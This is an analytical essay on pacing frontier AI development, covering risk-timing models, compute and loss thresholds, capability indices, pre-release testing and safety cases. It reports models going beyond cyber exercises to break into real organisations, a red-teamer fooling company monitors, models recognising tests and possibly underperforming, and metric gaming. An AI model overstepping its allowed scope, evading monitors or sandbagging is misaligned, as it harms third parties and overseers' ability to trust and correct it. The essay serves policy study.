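His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence reduced everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that launching kills everyone, then launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means when *x* is below about 97%.

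That figure is startling mainly because it is based on a choice between building superintelligence and never building it. Similarly, a patient who will certainly die without an operation should accept a terrible surgeon if no other will ever be available. The figure also depends on an enormous medical benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

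### How much risk is prosperity worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for rapid growth. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries the same risk of extinction each year people use it. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year.

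In Jones's example, another year of AI brings 10% growth, and a year of life is initially worth six times annual consumption. If the annual risk of extinction is 1%, the expected cost is 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, so people should continue. But they value their lives more as they get richer, and once a year of life is worth ten times consumption, the cost reaches 10% and they should stop. If the annual risk is 2%, the cost is 12% from the beginning, and they should never start. Jones says openly that he made these risks up, but they show how sharply the answer can change within the range of plausible guesses.

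How long people should use AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. Economists measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves a person's life by the same amount, and people should use AI for 40 years. By then they would be 55 times richer and would have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, there is a limit to how good consumption can make life, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have run a 4% risk.

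In a second model, people face the danger only once, when they adopt AI. Jones works out the highest risk they should accept. He also considers the case where AI halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

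Unless γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, is close to 1, even unlimited wealth justifies very little risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more wealth. Longer lives justify much more risk, because curing cancer and avoiding a catastrophe both keep people alive. The strongest argument for hurrying is therefore medical, and faster growth alone would not persuade most people in rich countries to accept the risk if they understood the odds.

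Poorer people have more reason to take the risk. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average would value a year of life at only two and a half times their consumption. That person should accept the 2% annual risk that the average American should refuse, provided the growth reaches them.

Jones's models leave out the most important option here, waiting until AI is safer before using it. He notes that waiting might be the best policy until the risk can't be reduced any further. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extends Jones's work by letting a planner pause while safety improves. Houlden later found an error in the code, and in the corrected version pausing is the best policy under some of the assumptions tested.

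The same omission explains one of Jones's odder results. When he gives more weight to the future and assumes that AI lengthens lives, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because generations of people would enjoy the longer lives. But later generations could enjoy them just as well if the present generation waited ten years and launched AI more safely.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's later calculations allow for waiting. He assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people keep dying at the usual rate. The optimal delay depends on the initial risk and how quickly research reduces it, as this selection from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows.

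| Share of risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are longest when the initial risk is high and research progresses at a steady, moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

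In Bostrom's model, the best time to launch superintelligence is when the remaining risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r). Here m₀ is the annual death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%, or 1/40, because the average person has 40 years left to live. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is about 19%. With a starting risk of 20%, the best wait is therefore only eight months.

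A death rate of 2.5% is too high for short delays. It would mean about 200 million deaths a year, three times the number implied by Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day. Carlsmith uses 0.75%, which is close to the real rate. At that rate, the threshold falls to about 6% and the optimal wait grows from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older. But with a realistic death rate, Bostrom's reasoning would justify waiting for years if the risk were 20%.

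The optimal delay also depends on how much people discount the future. Suppose the initial risk is 50% and research removes 1% of it each year. If people value each successive year 3% less than the one before, the optimal delay rises from zero to 29 years, because a long life centuries from now counts for little and people have less reason to risk their present lives for it. But if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life today, launching immediately is again best.

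Bostrom's more realistic version assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely. Until the system is built, researchers can't test it or use its abilities to help make it safe. In one scenario, where research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and then more slowly, the best delay is 1.3 years whether the initial risk is 20% or 50%. Bostrom advises moving quickly until such a system exists and then being prepared to slow down.

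Bostrom and Amodei both think that time is most valuable when researchers can study a model that resembles the dangerous one. Amodei believes this stage has already begun. Someone who thought current models were still too different from a superintelligence would follow Bostrom's advice and speed up. Carlsmith mentions a reason not to wait until the last moment to pause. Models well short of superintelligence might make biological attacks easier, so a later pause could take place in a more dangerous world.

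### A worked example

Invented numbers can illustrate the central disagreement, which is whether the reduction in risk is worth the value lost by waiting. Suppose that launching a very powerful AI system today has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that waiting a year would reduce this to 15%. If success counts as 1 and catastrophe as 0, launching today is worth 0.80. Launching in a year is worth 0.85 × (1 − *L*), where *L* is the share of success's value lost by waiting. Waiting is better if *L* is less than about 5.9%.

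If a year's work would reduce the risk only to 19.5%, the calculation becomes 0.805 × (1 − *L*), and waiting is better only if *L* is below about 0.6%.

The size of *L* depends on what people want from AI. Someone who cares only about people alive today might count the 0.75% of them who die each year. Someone who cares about the survival of civilisation might count the chance that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic destroys it in the meantime, which Carlsmith puts at roughly 0.1% a year.

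| What a year's delay forfeits | Value of *L* | Risk falls from 20% to 15% | Risk falls from 20% to 19.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that something else destroys civilisation | 0.1% | Wait | Wait |
| Lives of people alive today | 0.75% | Wait | Launch |
| Lives of people alive today, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | Wait | Launch |

If a year of safety research reduced the risk by five percentage points, people with very different values could agree to wait. They disagree when the benefit is small. Carlsmith thinks a reduction of 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year is enough to justify waiting, and expects researchers to achieve that quite easily for at least a few years.

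The case for waiting gets weaker as AI gets safer. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. At a risk of 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile if it loses less than 2.4% of the value of success. At 5%, the limit falls to about 0.5%, and people who care about present lives should stop waiting. For this reason, Carlsmith criticises advocates of restraint who would delay AI over a risk of 1% or less, or until someone could formally prove it safe.

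A permanent pause would forfeit all the benefits of more advanced AI. In the more favourable example, where the risk falls to 15% and 0.75% of people die while waiting, a chance of just over 5% that the pause becomes permanent would cancel the whole benefit of pausing. Future generations would lose the benefits of AI too, so concern for them does not solve this problem. Anyone proposing a slowdown therefore needs to explain convincingly how it would end. A slowdown that expires unless someone renews it is easier to defend on these grounds than an open-ended ban.

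The cost of a temporary delay depends heavily on whether future generations count. If humanity could survive for millions of years, losing a few years matters little compared with even a small reduction in the chance of extinction. Bostrom made this argument in 2003, but his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, deliberately considers only people who already exist. In a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, he wrote that he would not argue that this is the correct stance. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless called the paper's support for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Jones, too, treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each individual faces the same odds. Many people would think extinction far worse, since nobody would be left to recover.

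People alive today also differ in how soon they would want superintelligence. In Bostrom's model, the old, the sick and the poor should want it sooner than the young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He argues that a government that gives extra weight to the worst-off should therefore move faster. But some old people might prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake, and it would be strange to speed up AI on behalf of the poor without asking them.

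Company executives now make most of the decisions about how fast to go, and they may accept more risk than the public should. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. But people who care mainly about their own survival should accept even larger risks, because by waiting they could lose their only chance of a much longer life. Binder warns that better safety techniques might then not make the world safer, because such people could respond by launching sooner.

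## Can computing power or capability be measured well enough to base rules on?

A slowdown that applies only to dangerous models needs a way to recognise them, preferably before they are fully trained. Nobody can measure danger directly, so lawmakers have mostly used compute as a stand-in. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published data on two possible replacements for compute, which are how well a model predicts text and how well it scores across many tests.

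### Why regulators count compute

Compute has practical advantages as a basis for rules. Developers can count the operations their chips perform, and few companies can supply those chips, which also makes export controls possible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that developers plan training runs in advance and so know roughly how much compute they will use, whereas people often learn what a model can do only after training or even after release. It adds that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a high threshold affects almost no one else.

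The usual estimate for a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or FLOP.

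An inspector could check this figure against the hardware. Suppose the developer has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that they average 40% of that speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data. The run would take 52 days. If the developer reported a tenth of the true figure, that would account for only about 5 days, and it would have to explain how the chips were used for the other 47.

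### What the thresholds require

This model would be above the European Union's threshold and well below California's.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | How the number can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | The Commission can amend it without a new law |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents; the largest developers also publish a safety framework | A state department recommends changes each year, and the legislature decides |

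A model above the EU threshold is only presumed to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it does not, and the Commission can also designate a model that used less compute. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold as California's law. None of these laws limits how much compute a developer may use.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. It required developers to tell the federal government about larger training runs and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No known model had exceeded that threshold by early 2025, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025).

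### How a threshold decays

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, a developer could match the 200-billion-parameter model a year later with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is below the EU threshold, so the Act would not presume that the new model poses systemic risk, even though it would be as capable as the old one.

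Threefold is close to the standard estimate. Anson Ho and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Their range ran from a halving every five months to one every 14 months, or from more than fivefold a year to less than twofold.

Progress was probably faster in 2026. On 4 December, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that McCandlish credited algorithms with much of the recent progress and said that relying on a 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic has asked for a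 threshold of 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which makes the request more credible.

The disclosed compute figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong. But a reader replied that because the disclosure says "most", Anthropic's very largest models could have used more. Other developers have not published comparable figures.

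Lowering the threshold every year would keep up with better algorithms, but it would also cover more and more developers. If the EU cut its threshold threefold a year, it would be about 4 × 10²² after five years. A run of that size would cost less than $60,000 on the chips in the earlier example, assuming a price of $2 an hour each. Many university groups could afford that, so the rule would no longer apply to just a few rich companies. But if that level of ability is dangerous, a regulator who left the threshold unchanged would miss groups that could build something dangerous.

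Another option, which Heim and Koessler discuss in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), is to count "effective compute", the number of operations multiplied by how much more efficient the developer's methods are than those of a base year. A run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with methods three times as efficient would count as 1.8 × 10²⁵. But a regulator using this measure would have to evaluate each company's training methods, which are among its most valuable secrets.

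### Ability that training compute misses

Training compute is also a worse guide to ability than it was a few years ago, because developers have found other ways to improve models. Reinforcement learning uses compute too, but how much it improves a model depends heavily on the quality of the tasks and the grading, so two companies could use the same amount of compute and get very different models.

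Distillation can give a small model some of a large one's ability with relatively little computing power. Suppose a developer trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens written by a stronger model. By the usual formula, this takes 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fortieth of the EU threshold. The formula leaves out the computing power used to train the stronger model.

Many models can also solve harder problems if they reason longer before answering. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the 200-billion-parameter model needs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations to produce 1,000 tokens and a thousand times as many to produce a million. Its training compute is the same either way. In early 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that lawmakers around the world were assuming more capable AI would come from larger pretraining runs,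 while companies were turning to this kind of reasoning. Caputo also pointed to growing evidence that gains from pretraining were stalling, but that claim looks wrong after the pretraining gains of 2026.

### Is compute good enough as a first filter?

Heim and Koessler concede that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but defend it as an easy first filter for deciding which models need further scrutiny. Developers of models above a compute threshold would have to notify a regulator and test those models, and the results would help determine which safeguards were needed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute.

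The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. In her view, the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for governments to write a fixed number into law. Small models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Hooker suggested thresholds that move with the models released each year and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

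A filter that flags a harmless model wastes some of the developer's time on tests and paperwork, but if it misses a dangerous one, the regulator may never examine it. Heim and Koessler's defence works well for false alarms, which are easy to correct. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that a threshold of 10²⁶ now misses dangerous models, as one would expect from Hooker's argument. The EU's lower threshold has worked better, and the Commission can also designate individual models that fall below it. Lawmakers could also apply the filter to whole companies, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning still require enormous amounts of compute, even when no single training run does.

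Compute thresholds are much less suitable for setting the pace of development. 机器之心's Chinese account, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, even if it did not limit the speed of its internal research. If he is right, a cap at that level might not slow the frontier at all.

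### Pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure closer to what a model has learned. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a given milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

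*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how loss is calculated. The evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token in a text, then averages the results. For example, if the model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is 0.77. A perfect predictor would score zero. Perplexity is the same quantity expressed differently.

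OpenAI measured its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 is equivalent to raising the typical probability of the correct token from 37% to 47%. Small differences in loss can evidently matter a lot, but nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.7.

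Loss is available before reinforcement learning begins, and unlike an exam, it has no maximum score that every good model soon reaches. It also revealed an acceleration that outsiders could not have measured. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

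This need not mean that AI research had suddenly become seven times as productive. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong user suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the delayed improvements then arrived together. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that the test data were limited and that, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens.

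Twelve days after Pachocki's proposal, Anthropic published its models' losses and a critique. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that loss does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. This is clear from OpenAI's models, which Anthropic scored on an internal version of a capability index.

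| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores are 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A rule that prohibited any loss below 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is much more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have equal losses, but their scores are 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan, quoted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), writes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities "but not an upper bound".

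Losses from different companies are not comparable either, because each company uses its own data and units. Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but we can't tell from these figures which model is better. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that a third party could fix this fairly easily with a shared set of test data.

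They worry more that developers could game the measure. If a developer trained a model never to write the letter Z, the model's loss on any text containing a Z would be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. A company could also train for an objective other than predicting the next token, and it might be unclear whether that counted as cheating. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says that customers do not pay for low loss, so a company gives up almost nothing by making its loss look worse.

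A cap on loss could also change how companies train their models. Kaplan expects they would use smaller pretrained models and more intensive reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what people want. When Anthropic compared four of its models that had gone through the same kind of post-training, automated audits gave the smallest, Haiku 5.5, a misalignment score of 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, a better score of 2.67. Kaplan treats this evidence as preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested. Stronger pretraining also carries a risk, because it lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down where people can monitor it.

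Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit on loss if a reasonable third party enforced it. Apart from gaming, they mainly worry that researchers would keep discovering better methods during the slowdown. Once the limit ended or a company broke it, those methods could produce a sudden jump in ability.

### Capability indices

Kaplan would put more weight on what a finished model can do. Any single benchmark, or standard test, soon becomes too easy. The AI Index report by Stanford HAI (2026) found that frontier models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark designed to be hard for AI. A composite index combines many benchmarks, so it can rely on harder ones as older ones stop being useful.

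The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, which draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model. It gives each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results, which makes it possible to compare two models that have never taken the same test.

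The index is useful for following trends but rather imprecise as a legal limit. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7 and Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, each with an uncertainty of about three points either way. A limit of 162 would allow one and prohibit the other, although the difference between their scores is well within that uncertainty. The choice of tests and settings matters even more. Anthropic's internal version of the index gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 169.9, which may be partly because Anthropic tests its own models in their best internal configuration. Any law based on an index would have to specify the benchmarks and how much inference a model may use on them.

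The scale is also partly arbitrary, as with IQ. Ten points near the top may not represent the same improvement as ten points near the bottom. And because the score is a weighted average of tests, a model could become much better at something that worries regulators, such as designing viruses, without its overall score changing much.

Some benchmarks lose their value because the answers end up in the training data. Developers normally want high scores, but a legal limit on scores would give them a reason to want low ones. Kaplan argues that low scores are harder to fake than a high loss, because a company would have to make its product worse or lie to auditors. But a developer might train a model to do badly only when it recognised a test. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends private benchmarks, extra training on the tested tasks to bring out hidden ability, and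 automated auditors that look for signs of deliberate underperformance. All three require access to the developer's internal models.

Loss and capability indices can also lead regulators to very different conclusions about the same year. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, but the indices showed no comparable break in trend. METR researchers hypothesize that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until someone confirms an explanation, a regulator watching loss might call for an emergency slowdown while one watching an index would see nothing unusual.

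Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and combining a capability index with measures of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal reports that outside auditors embedded in the companies would check the results. This approach would measure the danger more directly, but the most informative measurements would come last. A developer can estimate compute before training starts and measure loss before reinforcement learning, whereas an index score requires a finished model, which the company's own researchers may already be using.

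## Can testing before release hold back a dangerous model?

Testing a model slows AI development only if someone acts on the results. In pre-release testing, the company or an outside body checks a new model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before release. If the results are bad, the company can add safeguards and test again, or keep the model to itself.

### From a finished model to a decision

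A company's own staff start testing a model during training. Outside testers usually get a nearly finished version in the last weeks before release. They often switch off some of the safeguards to learn what the model could do for someone who got around them. The most serious tests concern cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research, which could make the other three dangers grow faster.

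A common cyber test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one such exercise 43 times with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice then but no longer is.

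Testers can measure how much a model helps with biological weapons by running an uplift trial, which compares how volunteers perform on relevant tasks with and without the model. In a reply to a critic, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says that worrying results in such trials led Anthropic to put very strong biological safeguards on its models. In that case, testing changed the product but did not stop its release.

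Tests for loss of control check whether a model would deceive people or sabotage their work, and whether anyone would catch it. METR (2026) sent a researcher to spend several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so the same attack would be very hard for a model that has to plan in writing.

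Automated AI research is the hardest of the four to test, because the danger depends on how much a model speeds up a whole company. For one of its risk reports, Anthropic surveyed its staff about how they used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

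The company then compares the results with thresholds it has usually written itself, and in most cases it also makes the final decision on release. Federal testing in the United States is voluntary. The June 2026 executive order that set it up explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, as Koonin (2026) notes in *Regulating AI Development*. But the government used other powers that month to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

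### Who should do the testing?

Companies know their own models best, but they have reasons to test them leniently. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages of test results, but Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line Ball (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

| Tester | Main advantage | Main weakness |
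|---|---|---|
| The company | Sees the training process and every version of the model | Chooses what to test and what to publish |
| A government institute | Needs no fee from the company, and a law could let it block a release | Sees only what the company provides, unless a law compels more; exposed to political pressure |
| A licensed private organisation | Can specialise and hire quickly | May be lenient if the company chooses and pays it |

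Outside testers also need skill. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, points out that results are hard to compare when testers use different methods, and that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights. A weaker model with better software around it can outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Someone who tests only the bare model may therefore underestimate what it can do.

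A careless tester can cause the harm that the test was meant to detect. An outside partner built several cyber tests for Anthropic and told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The partner's systems were actually connected to the internet, and in four cases Claude models broke into real organisations' computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that the company found three of these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts but missed the fourth. A later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

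### The aviation model

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly supported transparency laws, which make companies disclose their tests but don't require them to pass any. In June, Amodei argued that governments should now regulate frontier models more like the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold for the four dangers. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it.

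The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei would limit the power to block a release to the four dangers and add safeguards to stop officials from using that power to favour or punish companies for political reasons. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and report serious incidents promptly.

This would take the final decision away from the company. Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, doubts that it would work, because the risks are broad, models have many uses, and the technology changes fast. He has a point about breadth. Engineers know what an airliner is for and have a good idea of how its parts fail, whereas customers will put a general-purpose model to uses that no tester thought of. But that is more a reason to expect mistakes than to release a model that has failed a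 test.

The details of any such law would matter a lot. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complained that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model, while overriding significant parts of state law. By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled this better. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing in November that federal law should mainly be a floor that states could go beyond, and that obeying it should not protect companies from liability.

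Amodei doesn't expect the aviation model to be enough forever. He thinks governments may need stricter measures if the most powerful systems come to resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aircraft.

### Evaluators inside the company

A tester who has a model for a few weeks learns little about how the company trained it or what its staff are doing with it. Amodei's September plan would embed evaluators permanently in each frontier company. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei cited the example of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

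Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving independent evaluators employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) names METR as the first organisation with this access, and SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, and EconoTimes reports that they can see about as much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can make them remove information in certain sensitive categories, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

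METR published its first results from this kind of access on 5 November. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The company wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there had been redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

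So the evaluators could disagree with the company in public, but readers had to take part of the disagreement on trust. In September, Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and companies can't get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is still serious, because if publishing the evidence sped up rival companies, transparency would work against the aim of slowing frontier development.

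Some critics think the arrangement is too weak. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable ties would normally have to step aside from an audit. METR has since published criticisms of Anthropic, which count against the suspicion that it would approve whatever the company did. Gyges also objects that METR has no authority Anthropic can't take away. That complaint is harder to answer, because METR, unlike a bank supervisor, has no government behind it and can only publish its findings.

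### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use. The company has to provide this argument, whereas in ordinary testing a model goes ahead unless someone finds a danger. A safety case can hold back a model if outside assessors judge the argument and the company cannot go ahead until it has convinced them.

Anthropic already writes something close to a safety case, although nobody outside the company can stop the company if the argument is poor. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe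 if some of this were wrong. The later claims partly protect against mistakes in the earlier ones, but the argument also depends on Anthropic having thought of the right threats, which the report asserts separately.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October. They read only the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight, because Anthropic had engaged them before it began giving evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented.

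The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

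This kind of reassurance ends once models become capable of causing a catastrophe. Their safety cases then have to depend on alignment and safeguards, the parts of the argument that Jurkovic and colleagues trusted less.

Strict testing before release could also hold back a model that is safe enough. In its May review of an earlier report, METR agreed that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on Anthropic's evidence alone. It relied partly on its own tests, and on the absence of any public reports since the model's release that the model had automated a key field. Assessors deciding whether to allow the release could not have used that second kind of evidence, so they might have held the model back.

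### The AI Futures Project changes its advice

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project set out an ambitious version of a safety-case gate. Several organisations with employee-level access would each estimate the chance that a company's operations would cause an existential catastrophe over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates and require the company to keep that average below a limit, such as 1% a month.

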